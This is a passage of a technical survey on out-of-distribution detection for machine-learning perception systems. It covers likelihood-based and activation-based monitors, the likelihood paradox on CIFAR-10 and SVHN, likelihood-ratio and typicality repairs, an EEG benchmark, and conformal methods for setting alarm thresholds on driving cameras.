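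### Flows, diffusion models and text

A single Gaussian describes data that form an ellipsoid. A normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms x through a series of reversible steps into a point z of the same dimension, can describe far more complicated shapes. Training adjusts the steps until the acceptable data, once transformed, follow a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|.

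The first term measures how ordinary z is under the standard Gaussian. The second corrects for stretching, using the determinant of the matrix of derivatives dz/dx, which is the factor by which the transformation expands a small volume around x. Where the flow spreads out a crowded region, the determinant is large and the density at x is higher. For the car widths above, a one-step flow is z = (x − 100)/20. A width of 130 gives z = 1.5 and log p(z) = −2.04. The derivative is 1/20, so log p(x) = −2.04 − 3.00 = −5.04, which matches the Gaussian formula. A practical flow uses many nonlinear steps instead of this single linear one.

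Computing the determinant of a general d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, which is too slow for images. Duarte and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which each step splits the features into two groups, leaves the first unchanged, and shifts and scales the second by amounts that a neural network calculates from the first. The determinant is then just the product of the scaling factors. The next step splits the features differently, so every feature eventually changes.

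Flow-matching models, which now generate many of the best synthetic images, reach a likelihood by a longer route. The network learns a velocity u_t(x), the direction and speed at which a point should move at time t so that random noise at t = 0 becomes realistic data at t = 1. To score an input, a program follows the velocities backwards from the input to its starting noise x₀ and computes

log p(x) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(x_t) dt,

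where the divergence ∇·u_t measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. Diffusion models add new random noise at every step when they generate data, but each has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution, and the formula applies to that.

This takes more computation because a program has to run the network again at every step of the integral. If one run took 5 milliseconds, 100 steps would take half a second, the same delay that a five-frame rule adds at ten frames a second. The exact divergence also needs a derivative for every input dimension, so programs often estimate it instead. Training takes less work because these models learn the velocities by ordinary regression, without computing a likelihood. Generative adversarial networks provide no likelihood, and variational autoencoders provide only a lower bound on it.

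For text, a language model computes the likelihood in normal use. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, so log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.001, the sum of their natural logarithms is −10.1. The sum falls as a text gets longer, whatever the text contains, so a monitor usually divides it by the number of tokens, which here gives −2.5. But averaging can hide a single improbable token. Adding one token with a probability of 0.001 to 99 tokens with a mean log-probability of −1.07 lowers the mean only to −1.13, so a monitor for single wrong words has to check the lowest values as well as the mean. The same product gives the likelihood of any time series, including a log of sensor readings.

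### Boxes and activation patterns

A monitor can also work without probabilities, by recording only which internal values occurred in training. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling run the training images through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output. For each class, they group these records into clusters and store each neuron's lowest and highest value in each cluster, so that the ranges for a cluster form a box. In operation, the monitor accepts a prediction only if the neuron values lie inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

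In a worked example, four training inputs of one class gave two neurons the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for that class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new input at (0.45, 0.50) passes, but one at (0.45, 0.40) fails because its second value is below 0.45. Each box requires storing two numbers per neuron, and the check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

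This method assumes that inputs of the same class produce similar values near the output and that the training data cover the full range of those values. It does not assume any particular distribution, and it never rejects an input used to build the boxes. But a single outlier can make a box too large, and sparse data leave the boxes too small. Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge every box by 10% for German traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

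A single box also ignores how features vary together. If widths in the car example ranged from 40 to 160 pixels and heights from 32 to 128, the wide, flat car would fall well inside the box. Clustering helps, because several small boxes can follow the diagonal along which width and height grow together. An "octagon" can help too, because it also limits the sum and difference of each pair of features. In the example, width minus height averages 20 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 9, but it is 74 for the flat car. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons on one layer of a digit classifier, but plain boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar digits with fewer false alarms. The boxes also took 2 seconds instead of 121.

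Activation patterns are coarser still. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record a 1 for each neuron with a positive value and a 0 for every other neuron, and store every pattern produced by correctly classified training images. They compare a new pattern with the stored ones by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. With an allowed distance γ of 1, a stored pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. This assumes that it matters which features are present, but not how strongly.

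Their results on 10,000 handwritten digits show what γ controls. The network misread 119 of these digits. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Allowed distance γ | Images flagged | Misread digits among them | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise that with γ = 2 the monitor rarely raises an alarm, and that almost a third of its alarms are real errors. But it also misses 100 of the 119 errors. All these digits came from the same source as the training data, so the table shows how well the monitor finds ordinary mistakes, most of which evidently produce ordinary patterns.

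*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines the two methods by using two bits per neuron, which distinguish four ranges of values instead of two. Hamming distance is then no longer a meaningful measure of how far apart two patterns are, because the codes 01 and 10 can stand for neighbouring ranges but differ in both positions.

### A benchmark on brain recordings

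Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared many of these scores in medicine in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a classifier can misread one because a clinic used different equipment or settings. They used two hospital datasets: TUAB, with more than 2,300 people whose recordings neurologists had labelled normal or abnormal, and CAUEEG, with 1,122 people labelled as healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. Each input was a two-second segment from 19 channels at 100 readings per second, or 3,800 numbers.

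They trained a classifier on the labelled recordings and a separate flow-matching model on the recordings without labels. To create data that was unfamiliar for a known reason, they altered the test recordings in five ways, each at three settings. The table gives the AUROC on TUAB for one setting of each alteration. Typicality, DoSE and SITN all use the flow-matching model but replace the raw likelihood with other statistics. Typicality measures how far the likelihood is from its usual value in either direction, and SITN checks whether the starting noise x₀ looks like a Gaussian sample.

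| Alteration | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Voltages measured between pairs of electrodes | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz removed | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
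| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Softmax confidence and three refinements of it that Bomatter and Gouk tried were mostly no better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel, by contrast, measured an AUROC of 0.95 for softmax confidence when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of scenes. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that the results differ because image benchmarks mostly test new kinds of object, while their own alterations change how the equipment records the same brain. The raw log-likelihood did well on shuffled channels but gave smoothed recordings higher values than genuine ones, which explains the 0.016. SITN was the best score in every row. Bomatter and Gouk developed it with a colleague, so an independent comparison would be useful.

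They also measured whether the scores could improve the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was right on 80.5% of unaltered TUAB segments, but on only 67.5% of an equal mixture of unaltered segments and segments resampled at 200 Hz. This implies about 54.5% accuracy on the resampled half, where guessing would give 50%. Rejecting segments with low softmax confidence raised accuracy on the rest of the mixture to only 69.3%. Rejecting segments with SITN instead, at a threshold chosen for 1% false alarms, raised it to 80.7%. The system then answered 49.5% of cases, which means that it rejected nearly all of the resampled half.

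On unaltered segments, the ranking reversed. Declining hard cases based on softmax confidence raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%, because a familiar recording can still be difficult to classify. With both checks, accuracy was 84.1% on the unaltered segments and on the mixture. However, resampling at 200 Hz is among the alterations that SITN detects best. When a filter removed only the frequencies below 2 Hz, SITN's AUROC was 0.604, and at a 1% false alarm rate most of those segments would go undetected.

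## When likelihood misleads and what repairs it

A likelihood monitor relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have low densities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption can fail. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The house numbers had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

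| Glow trained on | Scored on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph. The same thing happened with a PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder, and Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. But a Glow model trained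 on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

Newer models have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.105, far worse than chance. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the model's likelihood separated photographs with added Gaussian noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00, and a reversed monitor would accept the noisy ones. Blurred photographs usually had a higher likelihood than clean ones (AUROC 0.20).

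### Why simple images score high

A region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability, if its volume is small enough. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is greatest at the origin, and the log density falls by r²/2 at distance r. But the volume of a thin shell grows as r^3,071, so the probability of a sample falling in the shell peaks near r = √3,072, or about 55. Almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 from the origin, where the log density is about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower than at the centre. A monitor that raises an alarm on low density would accept the origin before any genuine sample, although sampling would practically never produce a point near it.

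Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the effect does not require a deep network. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this distribution exactly. If unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the model assigns them an average log density of −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to about 1,520 nats.

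Nalisnick and colleagues found that house-number images (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs had similar average pixel values, but the house numbers varied less. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow model, a second-order approximation predicts that the set with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters are, which would explain why averaging several models did not help. The likelihood of both sets rose when the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey.

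Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model is P_θ, the average log-likelihood splits into two terms:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q).

The divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) measures how badly the model fits these inputs, which is what a monitor needs. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the inputs are and does not depend on the model. Unfamiliar data can therefore fit badly and still receive high likelihoods if they vary little enough.

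The Glow results allow a rough comparison between the effects of misfit and entropy. House numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension to encode under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model of house numbers, so using the wrong model adds 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464 bits under their own model, 1.41 more than house numbers take under theirs. If each model fits its own data about equally well, this 1.41 is the difference in entropy, about four times the 0.33 bits added by misfit.

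Entropy may not fully explain this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if no image could belong to both sets, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give them high densities, so imperfect fit probably contributes too.

It is also puzzling that these models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them high densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image and stay among similar images. Simple images have few such directions, so they occupy a very thin region, and a model can put a high density there without giving the region much probability.

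Their illustration is a three-dimensional model with most of its probability on a flat sheet and a small share δ on a line. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 in the directions it extends and ε in the others. The peak density on the line is then about δ/ε times that on the sheet. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the line is ten times as dense, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. To explain why the dense region would coincide with house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows concentrate on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which both sets of images share. They also found that a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated samples lower likelihoods than handwritten digits. Poor fit to the training data cannot fully account for this, because the generated samples follow the model's own distribution.

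Finally, density depends on how one describes the input. A change of units shifts every log-likelihood equally, but a nonlinear change can reorder them. Suppose a detector's boxes are square, with widths spread evenly between 50 and 150 pixels, so that every width has the same density. The narrowest boxes have three times the density of the widest if we describe boxes by area, but only a third of it if we use the logarithm of width, even though the boxes and their probabilities are the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem credit Le Lan and Dinh with observing that this dependence makes likelihood unreliable even for a perfect model.

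### Likelihood ratios and the cost of an alternative

If one divides two densities of the same input, a change of description multiplies both by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this ratio is what a monitor should be estimating. A monitor needs the probability that x came from elsewhere, and by Bayes' rule

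p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x).

We generally cannot infer anything about this ratio from p(x) alone, because an input that is rare in the training data may be even rarer everywhere else.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density rises with x, so the best monitor flags large values, and its AUROC is 0.92. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is only 0.86. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, it fits the data very badly, but its likelihood then falls steadily as x rises, so its AUROC rises to 0.92.

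Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model's fit to familiar data got worse, while its detection of images from new classes improved at every step. So a developer who chooses a density model by its likelihood on held-out data may choose a worse monitor.

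Zhang and Wischik had already defended the ratio in 2022 as the principled score and not merely a patch for likelihood. Their main argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma: among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one with the lowest miss rate compares LR = p_out(x)/p_in(x) with a threshold. The ratio also converts directly into a probability. If a share α of inputs is out-of-distribution, then

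P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α · LR)).

With α = 1% and a ratio of 50, the probability is only 34%, because unfamiliar inputs are rare to begin with.

The two papers thus agree on the ideal score. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply p_out, and nobody has a sample of everything a camera might meet. Zhang and Wischik show that many published methods amount to different substitutes for it:

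- **A constant.** The ratio then ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does. A plain likelihood monitor therefore already assumes an alternative, one spread evenly over all possible images.
- **A large collection of other images.** A second density model, or a classifier trained to tell the two collections apart, supplies the ratio.
- **Altered training images.** Ren and colleagues perturb the training images to destroy their content but keep their background statistics, and fit a second model to the result.
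- **A file compressor.** Serrà and colleagues use the score log₂ p(x) + L(x), where L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits. This amounts to an alternative in which simple images are common.

To illustrate the compressor method with invented numbers, suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 in a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. Subtracting the model's figure from the file's gives scores of 2.0 and 1.2, so the house number now has the lower score and triggers the alarm. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why such corrections can work. With a second model R, the average log ratio of P_θ to R is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ), and the entropy of the incoming data cancels out.

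What remains depends on R, and the published results vary widely. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.299 for the method of Ren and colleagues. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured 0.851 for a likelihood ratio on a different flow. For a model trained on faces and tested on house numbers, Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.800 for the compressor correction, while Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.077. These corrections can also worsen a score that already works. When Kamkari and colleagues trained a model on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.987 for likelihood alone, 0.771 for the compressor correction and 0.302 for the ratio.

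A learned alternative may cover only things that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. For a car, ratios are therefore most promising against threats that developers can reproduce, such as a blurred lens or water drops. An overturned truck is harder to detect because the alternative's training data would have to include something like it.

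### Repairs without a second model

The typicality score, which also appeared in the EEG benchmark, is |−log p(x) − Ĥ|, where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training data. It rejects the origin of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian because the log density there is 1,536 nats above average. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790.

But a typicality test fails when unfamiliar inputs have ordinary likelihoods. On celebrity faces, the same score had an AUROC of 0.421 because their likelihoods overlapped with those of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also object that the choice of statistic is arbitrary. The origin is very atypical of a standard Gaussian when judged by its distance from zero, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates. A point whose coordinates are all 1 passes the first test and fails the second. Kim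 and Yoon's results suggest that the choice matters in practice. For a flow trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, a typicality test on the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.969, while one on the length of the latent vector had an AUROC of 0.006.

Kamkari and colleagues use their geometric account to build a monitor that raises an alarm if either the likelihood or the local intrinsic dimension is low. It can therefore flag an input that lies in a very thin region even when the density there is high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by taking the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image and counting its singular values above a cutoff. These values measure how far the image moves when the noise changes slightly in different directions. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.063 to 0.936, and performance did not fall on pairs where likelihood already worked.

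These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, which a developer could not identify without unfamiliar data. Bomatter and colleagues also note that the full derivative matrix takes too much computation for modern flow-matching models.

Bomatter and colleagues discard the likelihood. SITN ("Signal in the Noise"), the best score in the EEG benchmark, tests only the starting noise z. For familiar images, the values in z should look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so ordinary statistical tests can be applied to a single image. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with that Gaussian. A second statistic detects patterns between neighbouring values. It is the standard deviation of z's power spectrum divided by its mean, which is about 1 for pure noise and higher when there is structure. SITN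 converts both statistics to percentiles on held-out familiar data and takes the larger one.

On 19 types of artificial image damage, SITN averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64), a weakness that matters for driving. It also raised false alarms on some CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow failed to turn them into proper noise.

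Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, still uses the likelihood but adds random noise to each image before scoring it, with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α. Here λ is the image's greatest similarity to any training image, according to a separate pretrained network, and α is a constant. Unfamiliar images get more noise, so their entropy rises and their likelihood falls. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992. However, λ by itself reached 0.995, and it matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs of datasets. Replacing the image entirely with noise of the appropriate strength gave 0.994, so the likelihood was evidently measuring little more than the amount of noise.

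Kim and Yoon also tested SPEM with artificial similarity values that were only moderately informative. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM did then beat similarity alone, with an AUROC of 0.816 against 0.759. But it did worse than the plain likelihood, which scored 0.997 on the same pair.

Another substitute for likelihood is the error a diffusion model makes when it removes noise added to an image. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. The average difference in error between unfamiliar and familiar images is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise, and it is negative when they are simpler. If the second term is negative enough to outweigh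 the first, the model reconstructs unfamiliar images better, on average, than familiar ones.

DUO therefore adds a second signal, which measures how strongly values inside the network respond to small changes in the noisy image. It scales both signals on familiar data and takes their weighted average. Over 12 pairs of datasets, its average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method tested. It still did little better than chance (0.544) for a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on faces. Processing one image took 0.28 seconds on a data-centre processor, or nearly three frames at ten frames a second.

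The next table compares these repairs by AUROC. The results for the normalizing flow come from Kamkari and colleagues, those for the flow-matching model from Bomatter and colleagues, those for ResFlow from Kim and Yoon, and those for the diffusion model from Javid and colleagues. Each column heading names the training data first and the unfamiliar data second.

| Model | Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, faces | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
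|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Normalizing flow | Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Normalizing flow | Compressor correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Normalizing flow | Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Flow matching | Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |
| Flow matching | Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.954 |
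| Flow matching | SITN | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |
| ResFlow | Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 |
| ResFlow | SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| ResFlow | Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion | DUO | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.995 |

Most of the newer methods pass the standard test of a repair, which uses images of house numbers. Images of faces distinguish the methods better, since only SPEM, the similarity score alone and DUO exceed 0.7 on them. SPEM and the similarity score both rely on a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains far more kinds of image than CIFAR-10. Where such a network suits the monitored scenes, the similarity score is simpler than any of the likelihood repairs and at least as good on these tests.

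### The same objection to classifier scores

Li and colleagues mainly criticise monitors that read a classifier's features or logits. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so its features may not distinguish those classes from anything else. To show this, they trained a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

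To find out how much information the features contain, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor could not do. They treat its error as a lower bound on the error of any feature-based score. Even for the largest model they tried, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes absent from the training data.

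Irrelevant features impair detection more. Keeping only the directions that best separated the two sets raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set worsened detection of the others, so a developer cannot choose them in advance.

A photograph of several known objects tends to get a low softmax confidence even though it is familiar. On such photographs, softmax confidence and other scores based on logits barely separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC of around 0.6). A network can also give high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three unfamiliar datasets, using the usual threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Softmax confidence missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and three other logit-based scores each missed over 60%. Larger models did better,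 but softmax confidence on the best of them still missed 45% to 56%, depending on the dataset. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed about 95% of the inputs from a dataset based on image captions.

More familiar data does not solve this. Some monitors use a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and in a small experiment by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as it shrank. Training the network to make uncertain predictions on a collection of other images improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. This is a poor tradeoff for a detector that has to keep working in rain, since an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output.

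These scores can still be useful despite these results. A monitor that catches a third of unfamiliar inputs may be worth using alongside other checks, and the overlap between dogs and cats would matter less in a network trained on a thousand classes. But a good result on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence that a score will work well on another.

### Signs that a score tracks complexity

A developer can detect the likelihood problem without collecting unfamiliar data, most quickly by scoring a blank image. Under the Glow model of CIFAR-10, a constant image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for real test photographs (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). If a blank image gets a higher likelihood than every real one, the score is tracking how simple an image is.

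When acceptable images are altered in small steps, a score that tracks complexity improves as contrast falls or blur increases, and worsens as noise is added. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.19 for reduced contrast, 0.33 for fog and 1.00 for Gaussian noise. A camera monitor with this pattern would tend to raise fewer alarms in fog than in clear weather. The smoothed recordings in the EEG benchmark showed the same pattern.

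File size is a convenient measure of complexity. Bomatter and colleagues plotted several scores against the size of each CIFAR-10 image as a PNG file. Likelihood and typicality both depended strongly on file size, but SITN did not. The plot needs a curve, not just a straight line, because typicality scores can be high for both the simplest and most complicated images.

Looking at the most extreme cases also helps. When Bomatter and colleagues sorted a mixture of photographs and house numbers, the images with the highest likelihoods were simple ones with constant backgrounds. Typicality marked these as the most unfamiliar, even though they came from CIFAR-10. On a car, the equivalent would be a list of alarms mostly triggered by empty roads under a clear sky.

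If the density model can generate images, a developer can score those too. They come from the model's own distribution, so they should count as at least as familiar as any other image. If blank or blurred frames consistently have higher likelihoods than the generated images, training the same model for longer is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a different score.

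## Setting the alarm threshold

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a monitor flags 1% of acceptable frames, it raises about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Suppose the detector is wrong on one frame in 10,000, or about 11 an hour, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors. About 10 of the 1,090 alarms are then true, or 0.9%. Catching every error would raise that share only to about 1%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true.

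A per-frame rate also doesn't show how the alarms are spread over time. The same 1,080 flagged frames could form a single 36-second stretch, which might cause one unnecessary stop, or be scattered, which might cause more than a thousand separate jolts. *Reducing False Alarms in Video Surveillance by Deep Feature Statistical Modeling* (2023) therefore limits the expected number of false alarms over all tests. Its method multiplies the number of tests by the probability that ordinary background would produce a score at least as extreme, and accepts a detection only if the product is below the limit. For one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second, that probability must be below 1 in 108,000. Expected numbers can be added even when frames are correlated, so the limit still holds, but the method needs an accurate background model.

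Current monitors can be far from such rates. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar-based detector has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one such road user in 15.25% of the test frames (918 of 6,019). The last column below is calculated from that share.

| Bad frames caught | Acceptable frames flagged | Alarms that are true |
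|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

If a monitor flagged every frame, 15% of its alarms would be correct, so at the strictest setting this one is only slightly better. If errors were as rare as one frame in 10,000, about one alarm in 8,000 would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues also chose these thresholds from the test results, whereas a developer has to set a threshold in advance.

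### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to fix the threshold from held-out data with a known limit on the error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for alarms:

1. Hold out n acceptable cases that played no part in training the detector or fitting the score.
2. Compute the score of each case, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. For a likelihood monitor, the score is −log p(x).
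3. Choose a false alarm rate a, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, rounding up to a whole number.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when a new score exceeds that value.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th score. If a new acceptable case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are ranked together. It therefore has a 10% chance of landing in the top ten places, which are the only ones above the threshold. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. Even random scores would give 10% false alarms, but they would also catch only 10% of failures.

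The number of held-out cases, n, limits how low the false-alarm rate, a, can go. If a is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank exceeds n and no finite threshold is enough. A 5% rate needs at least 19 cases and a 1% rate at least 99. One false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second would need at least 107,999, and they could not simply be the frames of an hour's video, for reasons given below.

A developer can instead limit the miss rate by applying the same procedure to failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a grasping robot. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that with N unsafe cases, the lowest miss rate a developer can enforce is 1/(N + 1), which is 3.2% for 30 cases. The false alarm rate then depends entirely on the score. To catch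 95% of bad frames, the lidar monitor above would have to flag three quarters of the good ones.

### What the guarantee averages over

The exact guarantee is that P(new score > threshold) ≤ a, where the probability covers the choice of both the held-out cases and the new case. The false alarm rate of a particular threshold can therefore be higher than a. For n = 99 and a = 0.1, the rate varies from one held-out set to another according to a Beta(10, 90) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a rate of 13% would be unremarkable. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 held-out cases, which usually keeps the rate between 8% and 12%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses the same distribution to plan how much data to collect for a robot's out-of-distribution alarm.

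This averaging explains how Luo and colleagues can promise a 5% miss rate from only 30 dangerous cases. A fixed monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time, so catching all 30 cannot show with high confidence that a particular monitor misses fewer than 5%. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average miss rate over repeated rounds of drawing cases and setting a threshold.

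The rate is also an average over different kinds of input. If a tenth of the held-out frames come from night driving, a monitor could meet a 10% limit while flagging every night frame and no daytime frames. Setting a separate threshold for night frames, using only those frames, solves this if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough cases of each.

Correlated frames cause more trouble, because the argument about the 100 places requires exchangeable cases, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Ninety-nine consecutive frames at 30 frames a second cover 3.3 seconds of one street, and they may all score lower than any frame from the next street. Taking one random frame from each of 99 separate drives makes the procedure valid again for a random frame of a new drive. Errors can still cluster, though, so a 10% false alarm rate could mean that one drive in ten has alarms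 throughout.

Luo and colleagues argue that clusters of missed warnings matter little to individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but matter more to a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once. They found little correlation between missed warnings in two driving datasets, though the method does not guarantee this.

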